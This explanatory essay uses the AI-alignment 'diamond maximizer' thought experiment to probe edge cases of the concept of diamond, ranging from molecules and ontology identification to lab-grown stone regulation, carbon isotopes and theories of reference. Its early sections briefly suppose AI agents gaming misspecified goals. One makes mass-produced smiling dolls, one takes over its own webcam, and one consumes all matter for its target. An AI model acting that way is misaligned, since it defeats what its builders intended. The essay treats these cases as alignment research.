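# Edge cases of the diamond concept: laboratory-grown, isotopic, high-pressure and simulated carbon

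## The diamond maximizer and its definition of diamond

A diamond maximizer is a hypothetical artificial agent whose only goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial agents that pursue the goals their builders intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed it as an open problem in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Diamond serves as a practice goal because it appears to have an exact definition: carbon atoms, each bonded to four others.

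Four kinds of carbon are hard cases for that definition: laboratory-grown diamond, diamond made of unusual isotopes (versions of an element that differ in weight), carbon in other crystal structures or under extreme pressure, and diamond that exists only in a computer simulation. The ordinary concept of diamond may already determine whether some of these count. Where it does not, an agent with diamond as its goal still has to choose how to act, and its options are relevant to how people might extend their own values to situations they have never faced.

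### Why diamond

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a description of a computer program that would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The program can be designed for an absurdly large computer, so speed is not a constraint.

Human values are hard to write down, and a powerful agent given an incomplete list of them would do well on the listed values but badly on the rest. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a proposal to build a machine that maximizes outward signs of human happiness. The easiest way for it to score well would be to manufacture vast numbers of small mechanical dolls that smile. Alignment researchers call such a result an unforeseen maximum, meaning a top-scoring outcome that the builder never thought of. Yudkowsky argues that the complexity of human values is only part of the difficulty, because nobody can state the program even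 for diamond, which has a short, exact definition. An early wording of the article, still visible in the revision history on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, has diamonds "rather than paperclips", the field's older stock example, because diamond is easier to define precisely.

The builders still have to tell the agent, in terms its reasoning can use, which part of the world is diamond. It is fairly clear how to make an agent maximize something about its own inputs, such as a reward signal or a camera image, but a diamond maximizer needs a goal about the world outside it. In Arbital's companion article, *Ontology identification problem*, an agent whose goal is to get pictures of diamonds takes control of its own webcam and feeds it such pictures.

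### The counting rule

An atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons around it. The number of protons determines the element, and carbon has six. Two atoms form a covalent bond when they share a pair of electrons. A carbon atom can form four such bonds, and when all four go to different atoms, they point as far apart as possible, towards the corners of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces). In diamond, each carbon atom is bonded in this way to four others, forming a repeating three-dimensional arrangement called a crystal lattice. Diamond is so hard because a scratch in any direction has to break strong bonds.

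The proposed definition, here the counting rule, follows directly: to measure how much diamond there is, count every carbon atom that has covalent bonds to four others of its kind. Yudkowsky specifies *exactly* four, and admits as carbon any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. Time enters as well. The agent ranks whole histories of the universe by a score, or utility,

U = Σ τᵢ

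where τᵢ is the time that carbon atom i spends with exactly four carbon neighbours, as measured by a clock that travels with the atom. A stone that lasts two billion years scores twice as much as an equal stone that lasts one. Yudkowsky leaves the precise meaning of "bound" to the reader. Any crisp version will do, provided that its maximum does not fall on things people would refuse to call diamond.

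The rule originally said "three" instead of "four". Yudkowsky corrected it after a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked in the comments whether the number was right. The original wording was as precise as the corrected one, but it described graphite, in which each carbon atom has exactly three carbon neighbours. An agent built to that wording would have turned the universe into graphite and scored every diamond at almost nothing.

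### Trying the rule on small molecules

Even with the right number of neighbours, the rule gives odd results at small sizes. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has molecules in which a central carbon atom is bonded to four others, with hydrogen on all the remaining bonds. The rule counts that central atom as diamond, and so counts a cylinder of neopentane as containing diamond.

The definition errs in the opposite direction with adamantane, which scores zero despite its diamond-like structure. Its ten carbon atoms form a cage with the same arrangement as a small piece of the diamond lattice, with hydrogen atoms attached where the lattice would continue. But an atom counts only if it has four carbon neighbours, and four of adamantane's carbon atoms have three while the other six have two. Triamantane, which consists of three such cages fused together, is the first molecule in the series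 with an atom that qualifies, and it has only one.

| Substance | Carbon atoms | Atoms that count |
|---|---|---|
| Neopentane | 5 per molecule | 1 |
| Adamantane | 10 per molecule | 0 |
| Triamantane | 18 per molecule | 1 |
| One-carat diamond | about 10²² | all but a few in ten million, at the surface |

The rule plainly fails as a test of whether an object is diamond, but it does better as a target for a maximizer, because Yudkowsky's condition concerns only where the maximum lies. A kilogram of diamond scores six times as much as a kilogram of neopentane gas, since only one of the five carbon atoms in each neopentane molecule counts and the hydrogen adds nothing to the score. An agent with a universe of matter and plenty of time would make large solid pieces of four-bonded carbon. I would trust the rule less for an agent with less matter or time.

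If an agent on a fixed budget could make seven tonnes of neopentane gas for the price of one tonne of diamond, it would make the neopentane under the counting rule.

The counting rule could also require each of the four neighbours to have four carbon neighbours. That would exclude neopentane, but on paper a molecule of seventeen carbon atoms would still pass, and jewellers wouldn't call that a diamond either. IUPAC's *diamond*, an entry in the glossary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, also requires a cubic crystal structure, which the counting rule does not. This excludes lone molecules. It also excludes hexagonal diamond, which the counting rule accepts because its atoms have the same four bonds, even though its layers stack differently.

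### Finding diamond in the agent's model

Even if the rule were perfect, the agent would still have to apply it to its own model of the world, and the builders may not know how to connect the two.

One obstacle, which Arbital calls *unknown substrate*, is that the builders may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can define carbon by its six protons, and protons by their quarks, but there may be something undiscovered beneath quarks. A second obstacle, *unknown representation*, would remain even if the builders had a complete physics. A learning system stores its model of the world in a form it has learned, and a programmer looking at the stored numbers cannot tell which of them represent carbon. A tutorial on LessWrong likens the two obstacles to an unknown territory and an unknown map. In its example, the programmer shows the system graphite and a diamond and notes which parts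 of the model respond. The system then reorganises its model to save computation, and the programmer has to start again.

The maximizer's definition of diamond would probably first run into trouble when the agent changes how it represents the world. A realistic agent would not track every atom. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond well before it discovers new physics.

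This general problem is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things that a model contains. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein describe the technical problem as finding a goal's ontology within a world-model that may use a different one.

The problem is most acute when the agent's model changes. An agent might start with a model in which atoms have no parts and a goal that depends on the number of carbon atoms. Experiments then reveal the nucleus. A person in this position would conclude that carbon atoms had always had six protons in their nuclei, and would carry on as before. Arbital calls the corresponding step for an agent *utility rebinding*, which means redefining the terms of the goal so that they fit the new model and still pick out what the builders intended. The article gives no formula for this and reports that nobody has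 a candidate.

An earlier paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), did attempt something close. It considers an agent with an old model O₀, a new model O₁ and a utility function U that applies only to states of the old model. De Blanc proposes finding a map φ that translates each new state into an old state, or into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), or the average value if the translation is a distribution. To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the opposite direction and compares the two models' predictions. If a state is translated into the other model, that model predicts the result of an action, and the result is translated back, it should agree with the first model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will sense. De Blanc measures the total disagreement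 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and uses a search program to look for the pair of maps that makes the total small.

De Blanc tested this method on an agent whose model of the world was a corridor with four positions and whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc then replaced the model with one that had five positions. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor mapped to the corresponding ends of the old one, and the new middle position mapped about equally to the two old inner positions. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

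A five-place corridor is also very similar to a four-place one. Nuclear physics differs more from a model of indivisible atoms, and it raises questions that the old model could not express, such as whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon in the definition of diamond.

Another approach on Arbital is to search each new model for whatever fits a description of diamond. A loose description, such as "things bound to four similar things", also fits the silicon in a computer chip, whose atoms bond in the same tetrahedral pattern. A fuller version in the same article requires six each of three smaller constituents, evidently protons, neutrons and electrons. This excludes silicon, but also carbon-14, which the counting rule includes.

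### Four reasons for doubt

An agent that rebinds its goal will run into cases that nobody considered when stating the goal. These cases can be doubtful for different reasons, which are worth naming.

Sometimes we can't tell whether the word "diamond" applies only because we lack facts. A clear stone in a ring may be diamond or cubic zirconia, and a jeweller can tell which with a probe that measures how well it conducts heat. In other cases the word is ambiguous because it has more than one established sense. "There are thirteen diamonds in the drawer" may be true if the speaker means playing cards but false if they mean jewels, and they need only say which they meant.

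Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary along a scale, as with "tall" or "heap". Removing atoms one at a time from a tiny diamond eventually leaves only a molecule, but no single removal seems to make the difference. Someone who needs a boundary could draw it in many places about equally well. The counting rule avoids part of this problem because it adds up atoms, so no one has to decide whether a given cluster is *a* diamond.

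A concept has open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in the 1940s, if its past use and definition don't settle whether it applies in some unforeseen cases. An example would be a stone that passed every test for diamond from Monday to Saturday and every test for graphite on Sunday. People have never had to decide what to call such a stone, so two careful speakers could decide differently without either misusing the word "diamond". The puzzle would not come from missing facts, from multiple relevant senses of the word, or from the stone lying partway along some scale.

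An agent that mistook open texture for missing facts might keep measuring the stone forever, while one that mistook missing facts for a free choice could pick whichever answer scored best.

### Is the difficulty an artefact?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote under Yudkowsky's article that he doubted diamond was much easier than the goals people really care about. In the comments on the ontology article, he called the problem "an artifact of the toy example". He argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write out a model of the world by hand and then define diamond in its terms. Everyone agrees that this would be hopeless for a real goal, he wrote, and it is nearly as hopeless for diamond. He argued that a system that had to learn what a word refers to can keep learning in the same way after its model of physics changes, updating its beliefs about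 the word along with its other beliefs. According to Christiano, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently arrived at the same response. Christiano added that the people at MIRI with whom he had discussed it fell back on a subtler justification that he had not seen in print. He granted that getting agents to pursue things in the outside world at all is a real problem.

This has held up well as a description of how people build AI. Developers train today's large models on text and images and do not give them a list of the world's basic objects.

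Soares gives an example in which the problem persists even though the system learns its goal. Programmers train a system on outcomes labelled with the number of carbon atoms bound to four others. The system later adopts nuclear physics, finds no basic atoms in its new model, and becomes indifferent among nearly all outcomes. Its choices then depend on the slight chance that indivisible carbon atoms exist. This example is a weaker reply to Christiano than it looks, because the system fails when its programmers hard-code a tool for finding atoms in the first model, which is the sort of step Christiano rejects. Soares also suggests a remedy in line with Christiano's approach, in which the system could reinterpret its old training examples each time its model improves.

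A better reply is that a learned concept must still be applied to new cases. Suppose a system learns "diamond" from ten thousand mined stones, each correctly labeled. The counting rule may fit every label, but so may "cubic crystal of carbon" or "clear, hard carbon from the ground". These definitions classify hexagonal diamond and factory-made stones differently, and the labels give no reason to prefer one definition over another. Soares treats detecting such gaps as a separate open problem. Arbital also allows that the formal task of rebinding a goal may need to be separated from the task of classifying edge cases. Christiano's objection seriously weakens the claim that rebinding is a special obstacle, but it does not solve the problem of classifying edge cases.

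Alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) that edge cases need not cause much trouble. He imagines training a robot with rewards for approaching diamonds and penalties for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. If the training works, the robot steers towards typical diamonds, and nobody has to specify how pure a diamond must be or which molecular arrangements count. People, after all, come to want diamonds without first defining them. The argument is plausible for an agent that only has to make a lot of diamond, which is all Turner wants. He says he is not aiming for a maximizer, which he thinks would be extremely hard to get. Edge cases matter more for a maximizer. If some doubtful substance takes a tenth of the resources to make that ordinary diamond does, whether the agent counts it as diamond determines what happens to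 nearly all the matter within its reach.

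## Laboratory-grown diamond

A diamond maximizer would have to make almost all of its diamond, because natural diamonds contain only a tiny share of the carbon it could use. If manufactured stones did not count, it would have very little to do.

People have made diamond since the 1950s. Regulators, standards bodies and gem laboratories have all had to decide what to call it, and their written answers differ. A grown stone meets the counting rule just as a mined one does, but in ordinary usage some people reserve the word "diamond" for stones formed in nature.

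### Two ways of growing it

Graphite is the more stable form of carbon at everyday pressures, but high pressure favours diamond because its atoms pack more tightly. The older method of growing diamond, high pressure with high temperature (HPHT), relies on this. A small capsule holds graphite, a metal such as iron or nickel, and a diamond seed. A press squeezes the capsule to more than 50,000 times atmospheric pressure and heats it to about 1,400 °C. The metal melts and dissolves the graphite. The seed sits at the cooler end of the capsule, where the metal can hold less carbon, so carbon comes out of solution there and extends the seed's lattice.

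Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) works at a fraction of atmospheric pressure. The manufacturer puts a thin plate of diamond in a chamber with methane and much more hydrogen, and microwaves break the gas apart. Carbon-bearing fragments settle on the hot plate and build it up layer by layer. Some of the carbon settles as graphite, but loose hydrogen atoms strip graphite away far faster than they strip diamond. Diamond therefore accumulates even though graphite is more stable under these conditions.

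Diamonds made by the two methods have essentially the same chemical composition, crystal structure and optical properties as mined diamonds, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) trade standard *Jewellery — Consumer confidence in the diamond industry* (2015). The standard adds that the growth environment leaves differences at the atomic level.

### How laboratories tell them apart

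Nobody can reliably tell grown stones from mined ones by eye. It takes specialised equipment, as The Brussels Times noted in *World first*. This equipment detects by-products of the growth process. Most mined diamonds stayed hot and deep in the Earth long enough for nitrogen atoms to drift through the lattice and gather in pairs and clusters. In a grown stone, any nitrogen is usually still scattered. HPHT stones sometimes contain specks of the metal they grew in. CVD stones often contain silicon from the chamber, and a silicon atom beside a gap in the lattice emits light at characteristic wavelengths. Ultraviolet light also reveals the growth pattern, which is blocky in HPHT stones and finely layered in CVD ones.

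In November 2026, IDEX Online's *Pink 6ct Lab Grown Etched to Resemble Natural Rough* described a 6.06-carat pink stone that someone had shaped and etched to look like an uncut crystal from a mine, in what may have been an attempted fraud. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), a grading laboratory, identified the stone as CVD from its silicon signal and growth layers.

A laboratory can usually establish whether a stone was mined or grown, so a lack of facts does not explain why people disagree about whether grown stones are diamonds. The traces that reveal a stone's origin are incidental. If a manufacturer learned to remove all of them, no instrument could distinguish its stones from mined ones, but they would still have come from a factory. People who care about origin care about a stone's history, which may not be detectable in the stone itself.

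### The Federal Trade Commission drops a word

The best-documented decision comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Its guides for jewellery sellers had defined diamond since 1956. *Definition and misuse of the word "diamond"* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defined it as "a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system". In July 2018 the FTC voted five to none to approve a revision, and its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) removed "natural" from the definition. The definition still requires the isometric, or cubic, crystal system, which excludes hexagonal diamond.

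Diamond Foundry, an American grower, made the request. According to INSTORE's *FTC Removes 'Natural' From Its Definition of a Diamond*, the company argued that occurring in the Earth's soil is "not a necessary attribute" of diamonds. The FTC agreed. It reasoned that mined stones were the only diamond product on the market in 1956, but that laboratories could now make stones that "are diamonds" because they have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties.

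General Electric announced man-made diamond in 1955, a year before the FTC wrote its definition, but the crystals were tiny and meant for industry, and no jeweller sold them. The word "natural" in the definition therefore excluded no diamonds that jewellers sold in 1956, so it is weak evidence that anyone had considered grown gems and decided against them.

Jeweller Magazine's *Diamond definition amended to include synthetics* reported that growers applauded the change and miners did not. Martin Rapaport, chairman of the trading and price-list company Rapaport Group, made the sharpest complaint, telling the trade that the FTC had considered only physical properties and ignored "scarcity and value differentiation". He also said that the new wording let in "imitation" diamonds, which is wrong because the definition requires crystallised carbon and no imitation meets that requirement. His point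 about value is better, because much of what a buyer pays for in a mined stone is its rarity, which hardness and refractive index don't measure.

### What a seller may say

The revision changed less for retailers than the argument over it suggests, because the FTC kept its separate advertising rules. Sellers must still disclose, clearly and next to the name, that a laboratory-grown stone was not mined. They still cannot use "real", "genuine", "natural" or "precious" for anything made artificially. Sara Yood of the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, a trade body for legal compliance, concluded in National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018) that a seller who says "diamond" without a qualifier is still referring to a natural one.

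The FTC defines a diamond by its material, so a laboratory-grown stone qualifies, but its seller may not advertise it as a "real" diamond because of what shoppers would infer from that word. The FTC's guides are its interpretation of the general law on deceptive practices, not a statute, but it has used them in warning letters to eight companies. In those letters, it objected even to hashtags and web addresses containing "diamond" if the disclosure was somewhere else.

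"Cultured" was the most contested term. Growers wanted to use it without a qualifier, much as pearl sellers do. The Jewelers Vigilance Committee and the Diamond Producers Association, which represented mining companies, objected that it would make buyers think of an organic process. The FTC proposed to allow it with a qualifier such as "laboratory-grown", and adopted that position although none of the 21 comments it received agreed with it.

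The agency removed "synthetic" from its list of recommended descriptions because the word was likely to confuse consumers. Sellers may still use it, but not to suggest that a competitor's laboratory-grown stone isn't an actual diamond.

These rulings depend on how buyers understand the terms, and the evidence on that is patchy. The International Gem Society mentions research suggesting that consumers think a "cultured diamond" is a natural product, which supports requiring a qualifier. Growers also asked the FTC to approve "created", "grown" and "foundry", but JCK's *FTC Issues New Guides for Jewelry Industry* reported that the agency declined because nobody had studied how consumers would understand them.

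### Bodies that drew the line elsewhere

ISO's standard gives the same hardness, density and refractive index as the FTC, but also requires a diamond to have a cubic crystal structure and be "created by nature". It defines natural as "formed completely by nature without human intervention during the formation", and reserves the unqualified word "diamond" for stones that meet that condition. ISO reviewed the standard in February 2026 and left it unchanged.

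The qualification "during the formation" means that a mined stone can be treated later and still be a diamond under the standard. A dealer can, for example, improve the colour of a brownish stone in a high-pressure press, but must disclose the treatment. A stone grown in the same press is an "artificial product". The standard allows it to be called a "synthetic diamond", "laboratory-grown diamond" or "laboratory-created diamond", but not a "lab diamond".

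India, which cuts many of the world's diamonds, adopted a modified version of this standard in 2025. *Jewellery — Consumer Confidence in the Diamond Industry* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2026) likewise restricts the unqualified word "diamond" to natural stones. It also bans the term "fake diamond", which protects growers as well as miners.

Mineralogists also require a natural origin, but for reasons unrelated to consumer protection. The International Mineralogical Association, which approves mineral names, requires that a mineral form through geological processes, so a crystal grown in a press is not a mineral whatever its structure. The FTC's edit is therefore slightly odd, because it deleted "natural" but kept "mineral", which already implies a natural origin to a mineralogist. The FTC's reasons show that it used "mineral" loosely.

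| Body | Natural origin in its definition of diamond? | Names for a grown stone |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, before July 2018 | Yes | Laboratory-grown, laboratory-created, [maker]-created, synthetic |
| FTC, since July 2018 | No | The first three, or any equally clear phrase |
| ISO, 2015 | Yes | Synthetic, laboratory-grown, laboratory-created |

The name is still disputed. On September 7, 2026, the board of the World Jewellery Confederation (CIBJO, 2026) approved a recommendation that "synthetic" be the only term for these stones in its rule books, with national law taking precedence where it differs. Udi Sheintal, president of its diamond commission, defended the change by saying that the stones are manufactured by machines in factories, not grown in laboratories (JCK, *CIBJO Pushes to Replace 'Laboratory-Grown' With 'Synthetic'*). The growers' Diamond Producers Council rejected the ruling as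 biased (Dybis, 2026, *Diamond Producers Council Calls CIBJO's "Synthetic" Mandate "Biased and Deceptive"*). An American gem trade association is lobbying the FTC to reverse its view of "synthetic" at the next revision, due in 2028.

Although the dispute is heated, both sides agree on what the stones are. CIBJO's own text describes a synthetic as having the same chemical composition, physical properties and structure as its natural counterpart.

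### The grading laboratories

Grading laboratories assess a stone's colour, clarity, cut and carat weight (the "4Cs"), and buyers pay according to the grades. Using one scale for natural and laboratory-grown stones encourages buyers to compare them directly, and the main laboratories have changed their positions on whether to use one.

GIA began accepting grown stones in 2006. After the FTC's revision, it renamed its "Synthetic Diamond" report and added the standard scales, according to National Jeweler. GIA's *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025) describes the two labels that have replaced those scales since October 1, 2025. "Premium" requires the top colour grade, very high clarity and excellent finish. "Standard" covers a band below that, and anything worse gets no assessment. GIA has a sensible technical reason for the change, since most grown stones fall in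 such a narrow range of colour and clarity that the finer scale no longer separates them. Its chief executive also gave a reason based on origin, saying that GIA would stop applying terms created for natural diamonds to "a manufactured product".

Rapaport's *Belgian Lab Puts Kibosh on Certificates for Loose Synthetic Diamonds* records that HRD Antwerp, a Belgian laboratory, began issuing reports on loose laboratory-grown diamonds in 2013, matched their wording to that of its natural-diamond reports in 2019 and decided to stop in 2026, except for research. It still certifies jewellery that contains laboratory-grown diamonds. HRD's parent organisation promotes Antwerp's trade in natural diamonds, and an HRD representative told JCK that the decision was partly about aligning with it.

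The International Gemological Institute (IGI) has kept the full scale for grown stones and argues that consistency matters, Diamond World reported. It too has a stake, since grown stones and jewellery made up about 64% of its certification revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to IDEX Online's *Lab Growns Drive 73% of IGI Certification Revenue Growth*. The figures also show that many people are buying grown stones, but not whether they consider them real diamonds or good substitutes.

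### Structure for some purposes, origin for others

Whether people count a laboratory-grown stone as diamond largely depends on what they want the word for. A company that makes saw blades needs something hard enough to cut concrete. The hardness comes from the bonds, so it doesn't matter to the company where the crystal formed, and nearly all the diamond in industrial tools is man-made. Someone buying an engagement ring may want a stone that is a billion years old, or one that will stay scarce. A grown stone cannot be that old and probably will not stay scarce, even if its lattice is perfect.

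The FTC's guides use both standards. They now define diamond by its material but still define a pearl by its origin. Nothing in the process may have been "caused or induced by humans", so a cultured pearl cannot be called a "pearl" without a qualifier. The guides also let jewellers use the unqualified word "diamond" only for a stone with at least seventeen polished facets, a condition that concerns neither material nor origin. This is reasonable in a rule for shops but would be absurd as the goal of a maximizer, because the agent would spend part of its resources on polishing.

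The ordinary word "diamond" now looks ambiguous here rather than open-textured, because it has one established sense for a material and another for a gem from the ground. An engineer who calls factory grit diamond and a jeweller who says "that's not a diamond, it's lab-grown" are both using the word correctly. The case may have been open in 1955, when hardly anyone had needed to choose. Both senses have become established over seventy years of trade, so the maximizer's builders would only have to say which one they meant.

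Purpose alone does not determine whether a material counts as diamond. Cubic zirconia, the usual imitation diamond, is an oxide of zirconium. It sparkles, costs little and suits someone who wants a ring that looks expensive, but nobody considers it diamond even for that purpose. It contains no carbon, scores zero on the counting rule, and meets neither the FTC's nor ISO's definition of diamond. ISO requires sellers to call it by its own name or describe it as an imitation. The FTC reserves terms such as "laboratory-grown" for products with essentially the same properties as the stone they are named after, so calling cubic zirconia "laboratory-grown diamond" would be deceptive.

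Moissanite, another common substitute, is closer to diamond. It is silicon carbide, so half of its atoms are carbon, and each carbon atom has four bonds arranged as in diamond. But all four bonds are to silicon atoms, so moissanite also scores zero. Every definition in the dispute requires carbon in the right structure, and the parties disagree only about whether that is enough.

### A maximizer that wanted natural diamond

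If the builders instead gave the agent ISO's definition as its goal, it could not manufacture any diamond. It could stop people from burning or grinding up mined stones, since under Yudkowsky's scoring each atom counts for more the longer it stays in place. It could also leave carbon-rich planets undisturbed in case diamond formed inside them. Such an agent sounds much safer than one that turns every available atom into crystal.

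The ISO definition excludes diamonds made with human intervention. Read literally, this would not exclude diamonds that a non-human agent made in presses, however many it made.

The builders could change the clause to rule out intervention by anyone or anything that acts on purpose. The agent might then pump carbon deep into a planet's mantle, withdraw, and wait a hundred million years. This would satisfy the clause, because ISO's wording excludes only intervention during formation, yet the diamond would exist only because the agent had arranged for it. Mineralogists faced a smaller version of this problem at Laurion in Greece, where seawater acting on slag from ancient silver works produced new crystals. They accepted some of these as minerals but later decided to admit no more substances formed this way from man-made material.

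A stricter clause could exclude the buried carbon too, but it would have to define how much influence, and how long beforehand, makes a stone unnatural. That is a matter of degree with no obvious cutoff. The counting rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on how a crystal formed.

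## Diamond made of other carbon isotopes

Carbon isotopes differ in their number of neutrons, and the number in each isotope's name is its total of protons and neutrons. Carbon-12, with six neutrons, makes up about 98.9% of natural carbon. Carbon-13 has seven and makes up almost all the rest. Carbon-14 has eight, is radioactive, and accounts for roughly one in a trillion carbon atoms in living things.

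An atom's chemistry depends mainly on its electrons, and a neutral atom has as many electrons as protons. All three isotopes have six protons, so they form the same four bonds, and the counting rule gives the same result for each. But people used the word "diamond" for centuries before anyone knew about neutrons, and it isn't obvious that their use of the word determined which isotopes count.

### What an extra neutron changes

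Ordinary diamonds contain both stable isotopes of carbon, carbon-12 and carbon-13, scattered at random through the lattice. A grower can change the proportions by starting from methane whose carbon has been isotopically purified, and the resulting stones differ measurably from ordinary ones.

Diamonds with different isotope mixes differ most strikingly in how well they conduct heat. Heat travels through diamond mostly as vibrations of the lattice, and a heavier atom among lighter ones scatters these vibrations. In 1990 a team at General Electric reported that diamond with 99.9% carbon-12 had a thermal conductivity of roughly 3,300 watts per metre per kelvin at room temperature, about 50% higher than the 2,200 of diamond with the natural mix. Copper's figure is about 400. The gap widens in the cold, and a purified crystal reached 41,000 at −169 °C. The gain comes from having atoms of equal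 weight, so a crystal of pure carbon-13 should also conduct heat better than the natural mix.

Replacing carbon-12 with carbon-13 hardly changes the spacing of the atoms. Atoms in a crystal vibrate even at absolute zero, and heavier ones vibrate less, so they are slightly closer together. Researchers at Ford and General Electric measured the effect in 1991. The repeating cube of the diamond lattice is about 0.357 nanometres along each side, and each side is about 0.015% shorter in pure carbon-13 diamond. A carbon-13 stone therefore holds about 0.05% more atoms than a carbon-12 stone of the same size. It weighs about 8% more, mostly because each atom is heavier.

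These figures matter if a maximizer's builders are careless about what "as much as possible" means. Jewellers measure diamond by weight, which makes the carbon-13 stone 8% more diamond. The counting rule counts atoms, so it gives the two stones almost equal scores. Under that rule, an agent that could rebuild atomic nuclei would prefer carbon-12, because twelve atoms of carbon-13 contain enough protons and neutrons for thirteen atoms of carbon-12 if the agent can turn six neutrons into protons.

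A narrower definition of carbon would change the agent's behaviour more. If the agent counted only carbon-12 as carbon, an atom would qualify only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. In natural diamond, the chance of that is 0.989⁵, or about 95%. The agent would therefore have a reason to take apart every existing diamond and purify it.

### Carbon-14 diamond

A diamond made of carbon-14 would slowly turn into another material, because carbon-14 decays into nitrogen. In each decay, a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. Half of the atoms would decay in about 5,700 years, the half-life of carbon-14.

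Its score under the counting rule falls faster than its carbon content, because an atom stops counting as soon as it or any of its four neighbours decays. The fraction of carbon left after t years is

p = 2^(−t/5700)

and the fraction of the original atoms that still count is p⁵, provided that each new nitrogen atom stays where it is.

| Years | Carbon remaining | Atoms that still count |
|---|---|---|
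| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,140 | 87% | 50% |
| 5,700 | 50% | 3% |
| 11,400 | 25% | 0.1% |

On average, an atom in such a stone would count for about 1,640 years in total.

A real carbon-14 diamond would probably deteriorate as its atoms decayed into nitrogen. A decay releases too little energy to knock the atom out of the lattice, but nitrogen usually forms three bonds rather than the four that carbon forms in diamond. After a century, more than 1% of the atoms would be nitrogen, about the most found in any natural diamond. Eventually the stone would stop being diamond, but no single decay would mark the change. The boundary would be vague even if everyone agreed that a fresh carbon-14 stone was diamond.

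In December 2024 the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the University of Bristol announced the first battery made with carbon-14 diamond. Diamond in the battery captures electrons from the decaying carbon-14 and produces a small electric current, much as a solar panel does with light. A layer of ordinary diamond around the source keeps the radiation in. The battery produces only microwatts, but it should last for thousands of years, which may suit medical implants and spacecraft. The carbon-14 could come from the graphite blocks of old nuclear reactors, where it builds up as waste.

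The engineers routinely call this material diamond. Their usage is good evidence of what the word covers now, after a century in which chemists have treated isotopes as forms of one element, but it is little evidence of whether the word already covered such stones in 1900.

A diamond maximizer would have little reason to make carbon-14 diamond even if it counted, because carbon-14 decays, while a carbon-12 atom in an undisturbed stone can count toward its total for billions of years. The case is more useful for testing whether an old concept can settle a question that nobody could ask when the concept formed.

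### Pointing at a sample

An Arbital article raises the question of whether a maximizer that has just discovered neutrons, and has to rebind its goal, should count carbon-14 as carbon. According to the article, without knowing more about the agent, nobody can guess what it might take into account.

A maximizer built on the counting rule treats carbon-14 as carbon, because the rule identifies carbon atoms by their six protons. An agent that learned the concept of carbon before nuclear physics has no such rule. Whether its concept already covers carbon-14 depends on how a word gets its extension, the set of things it applies to.

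On an older view, "gold" applies to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, such as "heavy yellow metal". In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for the causal theory of reference, now the main alternative. On this theory, someone introduces the word by picking out samples and saying, in effect, "gold is *that* kind of thing". The word then applies to everything with the same inner constitution as the samples, even if nobody yet knows what that constitution is. Later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones and so use it for the same kind.

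The history of diamond fits this theory. In 1797 the chemist Smithson Tennant burned diamonds and found that they gave off as much carbon dioxide as an equal weight of charcoal. Jewellers had used the word "diamond" for centuries without suspecting that their stones were carbon. It seems natural to say that Tennant discovered something about the substance they had been talking about, rather than that he gave the word a new meaning.

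*Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* (Schloeder, 2025) sets out what follows if the theory is right. Kripke held that a material is pure gold if and only if it contains only the element with atomic number 79. Atomic number is the number of protons in each atom, so a lump of this metal was gold before anyone could count protons, and nobody had to decide that it was. By the same reasoning, if the inner constitution of the samples that fixed the word "carbon" was six protons per atom, carbon-14 was carbon all along, and the agent would only have to find that out.

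But any sample belongs to many kinds at once. A lump of charcoal is carbon, a solid, a fuel and a product of burnt wood. Philosophers ask which of these kinds a speaker named when using the sample, and call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), Joseph LaPorte gives the example of the scientist who named *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905 from a fossil that was also an animal and a big thing. LaPorte's solution is that the scientist said he was naming a *species*, which rules out the other kinds.

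Many causal theorists have added descriptions of this sort. Schloeder discusses a version by the philosophers Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in which speakers have a range of samples, a range of foils (things the word is not meant to cover) and descriptions that fit all the samples and none of the foils. The word applies to anything with the inner constitution that the foils lack and that helps cause the described properties in every sample.

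Samples of mined diamond don't settle whether carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond. They include carbon-13 but essentially no carbon-14, because their carbon has been underground so long that any carbon-14 it once had has decayed. Every atom in the samples fits the description "six protons", but also "six protons and a stable nucleus". Foils, the samples people rejected as not being diamond, don't settle the question either, since nobody in 1900 had a lump of carbon-14 to reject.

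### Waismann's gold

Waismann illustrated open texture in 1945 with the example of gold. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. He conceded that such things don't happen but argued that they might, so no definition of gold can rule out the need for later revision.

A causal theorist can accept that science may be wrong about what gold is, and that a surprising discovery may expose the mistake. Schloeder thinks this misses Waismann's point, because nobody in the example has made a mistake. Even if the theory of atomic numbers were correct and the strange metal had atomic number 79, people would still have to choose whether to go on calling it gold, because earlier speakers had never had a reason to distinguish "passes all the tests" from "is like everything we have called gold so far".

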